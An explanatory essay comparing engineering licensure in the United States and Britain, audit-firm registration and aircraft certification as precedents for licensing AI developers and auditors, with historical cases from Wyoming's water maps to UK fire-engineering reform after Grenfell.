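# Engineering licensure as a precedent for licensing AI developers and auditors

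## What a professional license is and what an AI license could cover

A professional license permits its holder to do work that the law forbids to people without one. Dentists and lawyers need a license almost everywhere, as do engineers in the United States who take responsibility for bridges, dams and public buildings. In recent years, legal scholars, policy researchers and lawmakers have proposed similar licenses for artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals would license the engineers who build AI systems, the companies that employ them, or the systems themselves. Others would create an official list of the outside auditors who check those companies.

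Engineering is an obvious place to look for a precedent. People crossing a bridge can't tell whether its designer did the calculations properly, just as people relying on an AI system can't tell how carefully its developer tested it. In both cases, a failure can also hurt people who never chose the designer or developer.

### Registration, certification and licensure

People use the word "license" loosely. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) distinguishes three arrangements by how restrictive they are.

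Registration is the lightest form of occupational regulation. People file their names, addresses and qualifications with a government agency before they start work, and may have to pay a fee or post a bond. For example, a town registers street food vendors if it requires them to sign a list and pay ten dollars but doesn't check whether they can cook.

Under certification, anyone may legally do the work, but a government or a private nonprofit body examines those who apply and vouches for those who pass. Hur and colleagues give travel agents and car mechanics as examples.

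Licensure makes it illegal to work for pay in an occupation without first meeting the government's standard. A patient who would accept a cheaper, unlicensed dentist, for example, can't lawfully hire one. Licensure has also become common. According to figures Hur and colleagues collected, state licensing laws covered about 4.5 percent of the US workforce in the 1950s, and by 2008 roughly 29 percent of workers held a license from some level of government.

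Licensure goes much further than certification because it takes away some of the buyer's choices instead of only informing them. People usually justify it by arguing that buyers can't use the information a certificate provides, or that the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. The second argument applies well to bridges and to some of the dangers people fear from AI, such as help with cyberattacks on third parties.

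The term a statute uses doesn't reliably show which arrangement it creates. In California, for example, a "registered" engineer and a "licensed" engineer are the same thing. A better test is what happens to someone who does the work without being on the list, and whether the list-keeper can reject an applicant who doesn't meet a standard. The same test applies to a registry of AI auditors such as California's.

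### A protected title and reserved work

Laws about engineers restrict the use of titles and the performance of certain work. Only qualified people may use a protected title, such as "structural engineer", and only license holders may do reserved work, such as designing a school building.

California's main engineering statute restricts both the practice of engineering and the use of engineering titles. Section 6704 in the *Professional Engineers Act* (2025), published by the state's licensing board, BPELSG, bars anyone without a license or an exemption from practicing civil, electrical or mechanical engineering. It also reserves titles such as "professional engineer" for license holders. For nine other branches, including chemical, petroleum and nuclear engineering, California protects only the title. Anyone may practice in those branches, licensed or not, according to a guide for local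 officials that the board issued under its earlier name, the California Board for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. Under this statute alone, an unlicensed person may do nuclear engineering in California but may not use the title "Nuclear Engineer." Anyone may use the word "engineer" by itself, as long as they don't use it to suggest a license they don't have.

A protected title on its own is close to certification, with a legal penalty for falsely claiming to be certified. A scheme amounts to licensure only if it reserves certain work for license holders.

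Britain relies mostly on protected titles. Anyone in the UK may call themselves an engineer, and the Engineering Council's *FAQs* describe regulating such a common word as "totally impractical". The Council, which keeps the national register, protects four specific titles, of which "Chartered Engineer" is the best known, and takes people who misuse them to court. Holders renew their registration every year through membership of a professional institution that the Council has approved. Anyone may do engineering work, except in some safety-critical areas with specialist registers, such as dams, aircraft maintenance and railway signaling. The Council would extend those registers where there is good reason, but it thinks broader limits on practice would risk stifling innovation.

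The British and American systems also differ in who admits engineers. The Engineering Council draws its power from a royal charter, a document by which the monarch creates an organization and sets its purposes and powers. According to the Privy Council Office's *Frequently Asked Questions on Royal Charters*, a chartered body generally regulates itself. The Privy Council, which advises the monarch on charters, can't investigate complaints against one, and its office knows of no charter revoked since the time of Charles II, in the seventeenth century. The state has more say at the start, because the Privy Council Office expects a body to have entry criteria (usually at master's level), continuing training, and complaints and disciplinary procedures before it may award a chartered title. Later changes to the charter or its bylaws also need official approval.

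State boards, which are public agencies, license American engineers as professional engineers, or PEs. Wyoming passed the first licensing law in 1907, and every state has had one for decades. California's board has five engineers, a land surveyor, a geologist and eight members of the public, so the regulated professions are in the minority. The governor appoints 13 of the 15 members, and the statute makes protecting the public the board's highest priority. According to NSPE, a professional society, the usual route to a license is an accredited four-year degree, two exams and four years of experience under a PE.

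A professional body could create a British-style title for AI engineers or auditors without any new law on who may build AI, as long as it could get a charter and employers valued the title. But a legislature would have to act to stop unqualified people from doing the work.

### A person, a firm or a product

So far, license holders have been people, and the structural engineer is the clearest example. In California, a structural engineer is a civil engineer with a further qualification from the state board, and only structural engineers may design hospitals or public schools. An engineering business doesn't need its own license, but the licensed engineer in responsible charge of its work, meaning in direct control of the engineering decisions, must file a record with the board of their association with the business.

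A license can apply to a firm, as it does in auditing. Under the U.S. Code, an accounting firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it prepares or issues an audit report on a company with publicly traded securities, or on a broker or dealer. In its application, the firm must disclose its clients, the fees each one pays for audit and other services, its quality control policies, and any proceedings pending against it over its audits. It must also agree to provide documents and testimony when the PCAOB asks, and its registration depends on continued cooperation. The PCAOB has 45 days to approve a completed application, reject it or request more information.

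The law calls this registration, but it is in effect a license, because a firm can't lawfully sell the service without it and the PCAOB can refuse to register a firm. It is an unusual license because the regulator doesn't want anyone to read it as a mark of quality. *PCAOB Registration Isn't a Seal of Approval, Regulator Tells Audit Firms* (Bramwell, 2024) reports that the PCAOB proposed a rule against firms making misleading statements to clients about their registration. Much of the testing of competence happens in the licensing of individual accountants, whose license or certification numbers the firm has to list. A firm license can thus add to personal licenses without replacing them.

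With aircraft, the permission attaches to a product. A manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which approves a design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes a process that begins with briefings and applications. The agency then decides which rules the design must meet, including special conditions if the design is unusual. The manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance and builds and flies prototypes, while the FAA inspects them and oversees the flight tests. A separate production certificate then authorizes the manufacturer to mass-produce the design. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness approval, which under the federal rules in the eCFR certifies that the aircraft matches its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

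"AI licensing" has meant all three of these things. Sharma (2025), a law review article, blames bad AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. It proposes licensing individuals by making AI engineers "obtain licenses to build commercial AI products", in a passage quoted in Schneier (2024), *Licensing AI Engineers*. An essay on the legal affairs site Lawfare makes a similar case and mentions licensing AI companies as an option that US regulators were already exploring.

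Product licensing has had the most attention in 2026. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a process for developers to submit unreleased models to the government voluntarily. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", a clause that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* identifies as the order's most important. Critics with different politics called it licensing anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the program was involuntary in practice, noting that within weeks the administration revoked public access to one company's model and had another company limit its release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion about the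 framework that the administration reportedly finalized in early August.

Under the definitions above, the order is not licensure, because it doesn't make it illegal to release a model without approval. The critics argue that if the government can get a release stopped or narrowed even when the developer declines to take part, the developer is in much the same position as an applicant for a license, except that it has no published standard to meet.

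### Frontier developers, evaluations and audits

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, called frontier models. Roughly, the company gathers huge amounts of text, code and images and runs a training program on thousands of specialized chips, often for months. The program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model gets good at predicting the material. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, carry out tasks and refuse some requests. The company then offers the model as an online service or publishes the weights for others to run. Developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it, because its abilities come from training and are not programmed line by line.

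A safety evaluation is an organized way of trying out an AI model. Evaluators pick a danger, such as breaking into computer networks, and write tasks that stand in for it. They give the model these tasks and the tools a real attacker might have, then score the results. Some evaluations measure whether a model can do something harmful, and others whether it tends to misbehave without being asked. Somebody also has to decide what score is too high. The 2026 executive order relies on a test of ability. It directs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.

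An audit of controls examines the company instead. An AI auditor, an outside person or organization that assesses a developer's systems or safety controls, might ask whether the developer ran the tests it promised before a release, whether anyone with the power to delay the launch saw the results, and who can copy the weights. The evidence is mostly records, interviews and spot checks. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that the process of developing and deploying frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

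Some US states have begun to require material that an auditor could use. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding and handling severe risks, and an auditor can compare it with what the developer does.

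Aviation regulators check the product and the manufacturer separately. Flight tests evaluate the airplane, while for the production certificate the FAA audits the manufacturer's quality system, including how it controls materials and suppliers. Neither check can replace the other. An AI model might pass every test even though its developer guards the weights carelessly, and a well-run company might release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. A law that requires "an audit" without specifying which kind could provide much less assurance than its drafters intended.

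### What a licensing law has to settle

Anyone drafting a licensing law has to decide who it covers, how they qualify, what they sign, who checks them, and what happens when they fail. The three existing systems differ considerably on these points.

| | Structural engineer (California) | Audit firm (US) | Aircraft type (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what the law covers | Designers of hospitals and public schools, and users of the title | Firms that audit public companies, brokers and dealers | The design of an aircraft and its parts |
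| What admits them | A civil engineering license plus a further qualification | An application that the PCAOB approves, and a fee | Tests and analysis showing that the design meets the FAA's rules for it |
| What they sign | Final plans, with a stamp and date | Audit reports, and a consent to cooperate with the PCAOB | A statement that the design complies |
| Who checks them | The state board, which investigates complaints | The PCAOB, which can demand documents and testimony | The FAA, before it issues the certificate |
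| What happens when they fail | Loss of the license; the person may still work under another engineer's responsible charge | Loss of registration, and with it the right to issue these reports | No certificate until the manufacturer corrects the problem |

For AI, even coverage is unsettled. In October 2026 the administration had not yet published the framework it drew up under the June order, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

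The penalty for failure depends heavily on whether the license covers a person, a company or a model. A company could replace an AI engineer who lost a personal license, but a frontier developer that lost a company license might have to halt all of its products at once, including ones nobody had complained about. Regulators do use the power to remove firms. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported in November that the PCAOB had revoked the registrations of 97 firms at once, the largest mass revocation in its history. Withdrawing approval from a single model would be a narrower remedy, but if the developer had already published the weights, other people would still have copies.

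## How master builders gave way to registered engineers

For most of history, nobody licensed the people who designed large structures. A master mason, who had learned the trade by cutting stone, usually ran the construction of a medieval cathedral or castle. The master drew the plan, made the templates for the other masons, hired the crew and stayed on site while the walls went up. This made one person the designer, contractor and foreman, though a cathedral could take longer than a lifetime to build and have several masters in turn.

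Master builders couldn't calculate the forces in a structure. They relied on geometry, rules of thumb (such as making a wall's thickness a certain fraction of its height), and their memory of which buildings had stood or fallen. Brandow (2015), in *Looking Back, Looking Forward*, a short history of structural licensing, notes that for some 4,000 years after the pyramids people built large and impressive structures without any beam theory. But builders got into trouble when they went far beyond what others had tried. At Beauvais in northern France, masons built the tallest choir of any Gothic cathedral, and its vaults fell in 1284, about twelve years after they finished it.

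A client choosing a builder could look at earlier work and ask around. In towns with strong guilds, the guild decided who could train apprentices and set up as a master. It could also keep outsiders from working, so membership amounted to a local license. The contract might specify the dimensions and the stone, name an existing building to copy, and require the builder to repair defects. Some rulers also punished builders for failures. NSPE's *Professional Regulation* recounts that under the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, from about 1800 BC, a builder whose house fell and killed its owner was to be put to death. The threat of punishment gave builders a strong reason to be careful, but it didn't help an owner identify a good builder beforehand.

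### Calculation and the split between design and construction

A rule of proportion can fail when someone scales up a design that works. Suppose a builder doubles the length, breadth and depth of a sound timber beam. The new beam weighs eight times as much. The bending effect of its weight is proportional to the weight times the span, so it grows sixteenfold. The beam's resistance to bending is proportional to its breadth times the square of its depth, so it grows only eightfold. The stress in the wood from the beam's own weight therefore doubles, although the beam's proportions are unchanged. Galileo published the core of this argument in 1638, and in 1826 the French engineer Claude-Louis Navier put beam theory into a form that working engineers could use.

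Once designers could predict stresses, they could work out most of a structure on paper. An owner could buy drawings and calculations from one person and invite contractors to bid on the construction. Canals and railways made this arrangement common during the nineteenth century. The designer no longer had to run a building business, and a second engineer could check the design by redoing the calculations before construction began.

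Calculation also made it possible to test people who had never built anything. An examiner can set a loading problem that has a right answer and mark the candidate's working, whereas a guild had to watch an apprentice for years to get similar assurance. Engineers kept asking for experience too, partly because designers still had to judge things an exam couldn't fully cover, such as the ground, the workmanship and the loads a structure would meet in use.

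American engineers were slow to accept this kind of training. In *The Professional Engineer*, a study for the Russell Sage Foundation, Brown (1936) describes the engineers of the early nineteenth century as a scattered group of surveyors, machine makers and builders of roads, canals and bridges. Most were self-taught, and others learned as apprentices. The country had 17 engineering colleges in 1870, 85 in 1880 and about 160 by the time Brown wrote. Practicing engineers distrusted theory for much of that period, which Brown attributes partly to British influence. By the time state legislators took up licensing, though, they could point to a recognized body of knowledge and schools that taught it.

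Meanwhile, reputation was becoming less useful. The economists Law and Kim (2004) argue in *Specialization and Regulation* that people in small towns could judge a doctor or other professional by local reputation. As Americans moved to cities and dealt more with strangers, they lost much of that information just as professional work was becoming harder for outsiders to understand.

### The chartered institutions in Britain

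British engineers organized first and relied little on the law. A group of young engineers founded the Institution of Civil Engineers in London in 1818. Thomas Telford, famous for his roads, canals and bridges, became its first president in 1820, and the Crown granted the institution a royal charter in 1828. The charter defined civil engineering as the art of directing the great sources of power in nature for human use and convenience. Brown's definition a century later is almost the same.

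The structural engineers' institution began much later, in 1908, as the Concrete Institute, when reinforced concrete was still a fairly new material. It became the Institution of Structural Engineers in 1922 and received its charter in 1934, but neither this charter nor the earlier one prevented non-members from designing bridges.

Serious failures did little to change this. In 1879 the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed in a storm as a passenger train crossed it, killing everyone on board. The official inquiry put most of the blame on the designer, Sir Thomas Bouch, an established engineer. Parliament did not respond by licensing bridge designers. In 1925 two dams failed above the Welsh village of Dolgarrog and killed 16 people. Parliament responded with a law in 1930, but it covered only large reservoirs, whose owners had to use engineers from an official panel.

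### Wyoming's water maps

The United States started from a similar presumption that people could do whatever work they liked. In *Occupational Liberty and Licensing before the US Civil War*, Wright surveyed 15,000 statutes and found that before the war American governments required licenses in the modern sense only from doctors, lawyers and ship pilots.

Wyoming, the first state to license engineers, had few large structures and little water. Anyone who wanted to irrigate land needed a water right, and the application had to include a map of the streams, canals and reservoirs involved. Clarence Johnston became state engineer in 1903, during a rush for these rights. According to NSPE, he found that many of the people drawing the maps had no training, and that their mistakes made it hard for the state to supervise the distribution of water. He and several colleagues wrote a bill that required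 anyone presenting themselves to the public as an engineer or land surveyor to register, and set up a board to examine them. The legislature passed it in 1907 over the opposition of people who had benefited from the lack of standards.

Luna (2020), in *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, instead attributes the law to a large number of mining permits filed by people without an engineering background. This is probably a mistake. Hur and colleagues also trace the law to water speculators who called themselves engineers, and they quote its purpose as ensuring that surveying and engineering "pertaining to irrigation works should be properly done." Luna's evidence is a remark by the state engineer that the maps and plans filed with permit applications changed after the law passed, which fits water filings just as well.

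None of these accounts mentions a death or a collapse, which is odd for the beginning of a system that people now associate with falling bridges. The mapmakers' clients weren't necessarily victims either, since a speculator who paid for a careless map may have wanted one. The maps caused trouble for a public office that had to rely on them, and presumably for neighbors with claims to the same stream.

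### Illinois and the architects

Louisiana followed in 1908, then Florida and Illinois in 1915. Illinois is the clearest case of two occupations fighting over the same work.

In 1897 Illinois architects won a law giving them the exclusive right to design buildings and supervise their construction. Chicago was filling up with skyscrapers, whose steel frames depended heavily on structural calculation, but the engineers who understood the frames had no legal right to take charge of the buildings. In 1908 the Western Society of Engineers began negotiating with the state's two architects' organizations to win support for a state building code and a separate license for engineers. Brandow reports that the building code effort failed in 1913, that the architects then lost interest in helping, and that the Structural Engineers' Act passed only after two more years of "bitter debate."

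Legislators also had a safety argument. Tall, crowded buildings were new, and according to a story Brandow heard from a fellow engineer, the legislature wanted to stop "the fools and rascals" from putting up unsafe ones. That may well be true, but state law already restricted who could design buildings, and the new act changed which professionals could do it.

The Illinois Administrative Code's chronology, *Significant Dates for the Administration of the Act and Rules*, supports this. The act took effect on July 5, 1915, and exempted structural engineers from the architects' law. It created a board of four structural engineers and a professor of civil engineering from the University of Illinois. People who could prove ten years of structural work in the state didn't have to sit the exam. In 1919 Illinois abolished the board and gave its powers to a state department. But in 1935 it added a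 committee with the same makeup as the old board, and barred the department from using those powers without a written report from the committee.

Then in 1941 Illinois barred other professional engineers from structural work unless they registered as structural engineers. This gave structural engineers, who had broken the architects' monopoly, a protected field of their own. Brandow says that NSPE, which represents licensed engineers of every kind, opposed separate structural licenses for many years because it feared they would split the profession.

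### Disasters in California and Texas

Luna identifies two states where a disaster led to a licensing law, and Texas is the simpler case. In March 1937, natural gas exploded under a school in New London, in east Texas, and killed about 300 people, most of them children. Natural gas has no smell, and nobody had noticed the leak. In response, Texas passed one law requiring gas suppliers to add a strong-smelling chemical and another requiring engineers to register.

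The first law dealt directly with what had gone wrong. The second was a more general remedy that engineers had already obtained in most of the country. By Luna's count, 40 states regulated at least some engineers by then. The explosion probably explains why Texas acted in 1937 and not a few years later, but not why registration was the remedy already available. According to Luna, the laws prompted by disasters passed much faster than those elsewhere, which sometimes took more than four years of discussion.

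The reason for California's law is harder to establish. The St. Francis Dam, which held water for Los Angeles, failed just before midnight on March 12, 1928, and killed an estimated 400 people. The next year California began to register civil engineers. Luna says that the investigation into the disaster led to the registration law and to a dam safety program that covered city-owned dams. Brandow's account of the same law doesn't mention the dam. It emphasizes the growth of Los Angeles and San Francisco and the earthquakes of 1906 and 1925, and says that civil engineers "managed to get" the law passed. The two accounts are compatible, though the timing supports Luna's. Most likely, engineers already wanted a law and the dam's failure helped them get it passed, but that is partly a guess.

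A license probably would not have prevented the disaster. William Mulholland, who designed the dam, was the self-taught head of the city's water department and one of the most celebrated water engineers in the country. A law like the one in Illinois, which admitted established practitioners on their record, would almost certainly have admitted him.

California's structural engineers sought their own licensing act at about the same time but failed to get one. They settled for a protected title in 1931, and gained the exclusive right to do certain work only after the Long Beach earthquake of 1933 wrecked school buildings across Southern California. This is good evidence that danger influences licensing laws, because the engineers had asked for the same right before the earthquake and had not persuaded the legislature.

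### The civil engineers' society changes its mind

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), founded in 1852 and the oldest national engineering society, opposed licensing for years. Hur and colleagues report that it backed the Wyoming law but otherwise resisted state licensing. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, add that it worked to defeat bills in several states. This opposition suggests that licensing was not simply a way for the profession to limit competition, since the ASCE should then have led the campaign for it.

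One possible reason is that the society already had a credential to protect. By the 1930s, according to Brown, a full member had to be at least 35 and have twelve years of practice, including five in responsible charge of work. A state license with lower requirements would have given less experienced rivals an official credential that competed with membership.

The society changed its position around 1910, when it issued a model licensing law for states to copy. Hur and colleagues attribute the change partly to a wish to keep up with medicine and law, which had already accepted licensing. The society's members were worried about their standing. J. A. Bensel (1910), in *Transactions of the American Society of Civil Engineers, Vol. LXX*, warned its summer convention that engineers lagged behind other professionals in "professional spirit." Three years later the board appointed a committee to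 prepare a code of ethics, which the members approved in September 1914. ASCE (2007) attributes the board's decision to a growing view that the profession needed a code to maintain its status beside medicine and law. The model law may also have been defensive, because if the society couldn't stop licensing, it had good reason to want a say in the terms. By the time of the *American Society of Civil Engineers Position Paper* (1965), the society was endorsing registration as in the best interest of the public.

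Some of the society's standards carried over into the new system. In 1920 representatives of seven state boards formed a national council to coordinate their rules, and the council later offered a certificate for engineers who worked in several states. Brown lists three ways to qualify. Two combined active practice with a degree or an exam. The third required engineers to be at least 35, with twelve years of practice and five years in responsible charge, which was nearly the same as the society's test for full membership.

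Other engineers campaigned for licensing much more eagerly. The bridge builder David Steinman, who founded the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the early 1930s, promoted licensing laws as the best way for engineers to raise their public stature. Only registered engineers could join the society. Brown writes that it emphasized its members' "social and economic welfare" and sought a registration law in every state.

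Registration laws spread quickly during the Depression, when by Brown's account thousands of engineers had been out of work for a long time or were earning very little. NSPE counts 28 states with such laws in 1934 and another 17 that adopted them between 1935 and 1940, partly through its members' efforts. Brown's figures imply a higher count of 35 states by 1935, perhaps because some lists include laws that covered only one branch of engineering. Montana was the last state to adopt a law, in 1947.

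### Danger, ignorance or rivalry

The cases suggest three explanations for licensing. Legislators may have wanted to protect the public from dangerous work, or to help buyers who couldn't tell good practitioners from bad ones. Or they may have given in to an occupation that wanted to keep competitors out or take work from a rival.

Danger alone explains little about when states began to license engineers. In 1889 a dam failed above Johnstown, Pennsylvania, and the flood killed more than 2,200 people, yet no state licensed engineers until 18 years later, when Wyoming did so because of bad maps. In Texas and California, danger seems to have prompted the states to adopt measures that engineers elsewhere had already worked out.

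Law and Kim tried to separate the other two explanations statistically. They took 11 occupations, including engineers, architects, doctors and barbers, and looked at when each state first licensed them between 1880 and 1930. For each occupation they estimated an equation that, leaving out the error term, looks like this:

log[p / (1 − p)] = λ + θU + π(L/P) + ρ(L/P)²

Here p is the probability that a state adopts a licensing law by a given census year. U is the share of its people who live in cities, used as a proxy for buyers' ignorance because city people deal with strangers. L/P is the number of people in the occupation divided by the state's population, used as a proxy for the occupation's political strength. The squared term allows for the possibility that a very large group is harder to organize. If θ is positive, more urban states licensed the occupation sooner. If π is positive, states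 with more practitioners per resident also licensed it sooner, at least until the squared term offsets the effect.

More urban states licensed architects, attorneys, doctors and veterinarians sooner. For engineers, urbanization had no statistically significant effect, but the number of engineers did. Other things being equal, states also licensed engineers later than barbers. This seems to count against the idea that buyers' ignorance drove engineering licensing, and to support the idea that organized engineers did.

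Law and Kim nevertheless conclude that, across the 11 occupations, the evidence from this period fits buyers' ignorance better than a grab for monopoly. The number of architects, dentists, doctors and veterinarians grew more slowly once states licensed them, but the number of engineers did not. So if engineers were after a monopoly, they had not gained much of one by 1930. Law and Kim attribute this to the fact that most engineers were hired by firms, which could judge them. They quote a claim in a trade journal, the *American Machinist*, that engineers did not need a code of ethics because the employer was "usually more or less of an engineer himself."

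Their strongest evidence comes from medicine. States with stricter medical licensing had fewer infant and maternal deaths and fewer deaths from appendicitis, where a competent doctor could make a difference, but no fewer deaths from cancer, where doctors could do little. Stricter licensing didn't raise doctors' incomes, and it went along with more malpractice cases in the appeals courts, results a doctors' cartel would not have wanted. The test is clever, but nobody has run the equivalent for bridges, and a patient choosing a doctor is in a very different position from a railroad hiring an engineer.

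There are other reasons for caution about the engineering results. Both theories predict that practitioners will support licensing, as Law and Kim acknowledge, so the link with the number of engineers doesn't show what the engineers wanted from it. The numbers are also unreliable. They come from the census, which Brown complained had never separated professional engineers from lower grades. It counted electricians as engineers in 1890 and grouped them with electrical engineers in 1910. The data also stop in 1930, just before the Depression years when so many states adopted licensing. Rivalry may have mattered more in the 1930s than in the decades Law and Kim studied.

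Law and Kim's theory also doesn't fit architects well. Firms bought most architects' services too, so the theory implies little need for strict licensing, yet licensing slowed the occupation's growth. Law and Kim treat architects as an exception. One reason for the exception may be that architects obtained exclusive rights to work that another profession could also do, as they did in Illinois.

Carollo and colleagues have since repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, with more than 250 occupations and laws from 1870 to 2020. They scored each occupation on how serious its errors could be, how complex its tasks were and how much it dealt with people. Occupations that scored higher on any of these tended to get licensed earlier, which supports the public-protection view. But before 1940, occupations that faced more competition from new immigrants also got licensed earlier, which is hard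 to explain by public safety. The chance of regulation also rose by about 20 percentage points in the five years after practitioners founded a state association.

That last result covers nine occupations together. For civil engineers alone, Carollo and colleagues found no relationship, and they suggest that ASCE's early opposition may be the reason. This fits the history well. An association of practitioners can use its influence to support licensing or to oppose it. In the June 2026 version of their study, Carollo and colleagues still conclude that public and private interests both shaped the laws.

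### Who ended up with a license

No single explanation fits every state. The usual economic explanation, that buyers can't judge the work, fits best when it includes other people who rely on the work. Often the person who couldn't judge it was the official in Wyoming who received the map, or the family whose children attended a school that somebody else had commissioned. Rivalry explains much of how the occupations divided the work, and the Illinois law in particular. Disasters mostly affected when the laws passed.

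This helps explain why licenses are more common in some fields of engineering than others today. About 31 percent of civil engineers held one in 2012, compared with about 9 percent of electrical engineers, according to survey figures cited by Hur and colleagues. Civil engineers are much more likely to work on public structures and submit plans to a public authority, while an electrical engineer who designs motors for a manufacturer has an employer who can test them.

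An engineer who trains models at a frontier developer looks more like the motor designer because the employer can judge the work, but the resemblance is incomplete because a failure could also hurt outsiders. An AI auditor is closer to the Wyoming mapmaker. The auditor produces a document about something valuable, the developer who pays for it may be happy with a careless one, and a public official who can't redo the work has to rely on it. If AI licensing follows the engineering precedent, auditors are more likely than developers' engineers to be licensed first. Established audit firms would probably help write the entry test, and their own staff might never have to take it.

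## Protected titles, reserved work and exemptions

A legislature that wants to license engineers has to define which work requires a license. Engineering includes designing both suspension bridges and toasters, and few people think designing a toaster should require a state exam. Lawmakers can protect a title, reserve some tasks for the people who hold it, and exempt groups that the general rule would otherwise cover. These choices can make the law much narrower than its name suggests. Most American engineers neither have nor need a license, even though every US state licenses engineers.

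### How California came to reserve school design

Brandow recounts that California's structural engineers sought the architects' support for a separate law but in 1931 settled for an amendment to the civil engineers' law. The amendment gave them a title but reserved no class of building for people who held it, so civil engineers without the title could go on designing the same towers and schools as before.

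The Long Beach earthquake wrecked schools on the evening of March 10, 1933, when they were empty. The California legislature responded that spring with the Riley Act, which required designers to allow for earthquakes, and the Field Act, which required licensed structural engineers for school buildings. The Field Act also had a state office check the plans and required inspection during construction, so legislators weren't relying on the designer's license alone. Years later, the legislature extended the rule to hospitals.

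The 1931 law probably made it easier for the legislature to reserve school design within about a month of the earthquake. California already had a legal definition of a structural engineer and a way to qualify as one, so the legislature did not have to create the credential first.

The title may also have had some effect on work that the law didn't reserve for those who held it. Brandow writes that licensed structural engineers design the vast majority of California's significant structures, including those that don't legally need one. Brandow gives no count, and is a structural engineer who has campaigned for wider licensing. But the claim is plausible, because the owner of a forty-story tower, unlike parents sending a child to the local school, usually has lenders and insurers who ask about the designer.

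### Significant structures

Most states have not gone as far as Illinois, which reserves structural work in general for licensed structural engineers. In Utah and Washington, professional engineers without a structural license may design ordinary structures, but only licensed structural engineers may design "significant structures". Washington's statute defines these mostly by size and use, and they include occupied buildings of five or more stories, structures more than 100 feet tall, and places where more than 300 people gather in one area.

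Basing the exemption on the number of stories ties it to how many people a failure could hurt. The rule is also easy to apply, because an official can count the stories on a drawing and an owner can't conceal an extra one. It works less well near the limit, where a four-story apartment building may be just as hard to design as a five-story one. Proposals to license AI developers use thresholds of computing power or revenue for a similar purpose, but outsiders can't see either as easily as the height of a building.

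Reserving work for holders of a new license also takes it away from people who already do it. Both states let professional engineers who were already designing structures get the new license without another exam. Brandow considers this important to the laws' wide support.

### Fire engineers after Grenfell

Britain is in the process of defining and regulating fire engineering. Fire engineers work out how a fire would develop in a building and how the people inside would escape. On June 14, 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block with combustible cladding, and killed 72 people. At the time, the law neither protected the title "fire engineer" nor reserved any work for people with the relevant training. Some fire engineers became chartered voluntarily. In February 2025, a housing minister, Alex Norris, told Parliament that the profession was still "undefined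 and not regulated in law", according to Parallel Parliament's *Institution of Fire Engineers* (2025).

Fire engineers had worked on the tower. During its refurbishment, the consultancy Exova drafted a fire safety strategy. Exova wrote that it expected the changes not to make it easier for fire to spread up the outside, and promised to confirm this with an analysis in a later version, which it never produced. In its final report, published in September 2024, the public inquiry into the fire held Exova partly responsible for the building's dangerous condition.

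The inquiry recommended that the law protect the profession and that an independent body regulate it. It also recommended that every application to build or refurbish a higher-risk building (mostly residential blocks at least 18 meters or seven stories tall) include a strategy from a registered fire engineer. The engineer would review and resubmit the strategy on completion, which would have made it hard to leave a document like Exova's unfinished.

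The government accepted these recommendations and asked a panel of experts what a competent fire engineer should know. The Fire Engineers Advisory Panel's *Authoritative Statement* (2025) proposed the fire safety strategy as the central piece of reserved work. Fire engineers had no agreed definition of such a strategy, so the Panel wrote one. The strategy should show how the building will perform throughout a fire and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind that prediction. It should explain how the safety systems depend on or conflict with one another, and how the design protects everyone inside, including people who can't leave quickly. It should also include a plan for firefighters and a schedule of inspections for the life of the building.

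The Panel wanted to protect the title so that the public could trust that anyone using it had met the standard, and to reserve the work so that it was clear who was responsible for the fire safety strategy. On a large project, the architect, the structural engineer and the electrical engineer all make decisions that affect fire safety, and the fire engineer's job is to make those decisions work together. If the law doesn't give that job to anyone, an owner can divide it up until nobody is responsible for the whole building.

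*Next steps on fire engineering profession reform* (UK government, December 2025) accepted the Panel's principles. The government promised to legislate so that only registered people could use the title or do the restricted work, and to consult on the details in 2026. Existing fire engineers would have to demonstrate their competence regardless of experience, which is stricter than the approach in Utah and Washington.

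None of this is law yet. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists the recommendation to protect the profession as still in progress and gives no date for the promised consultation. By then the government had set up a Transitional Board of regulators, professional bodies and experts to advise on standards and routes to registration, and was offering universities £13 million to expand fire engineering teaching. In May, the housing ministry (MHCLG) put out a broader call for evidence, *Strategy for the built environment professions, trades and occupations* (2026), which left out fire engineers because the ministry was dealing with them separately.

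The new rules need an act of Parliament, and the government hasn't decided who will enforce them. One possibility is the single construction regulator it plans to create. According to Tresham, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, the government has promised to legislate for that regulator "as soon as parliamentary time allows", but doesn't expect implementation to begin before 2028. An expert group is studying how professional activities relate to public risk. Fire Safety Matters' *Single Construction Regulator and Fire Engineering* reports that the group's work may inform decisions about reserving other building functions.

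Wilkinson (2026) argues in *A single construction regulator* that the new system must distinguish between being on the register and being competent for a particular project. Wilkinson advises the Institution of Fire Engineers, which hopes to have a role in the system, but the point is a good one, because an engineer who has spent twenty years on warehouses might be properly registered and still be the wrong person for a hospital.

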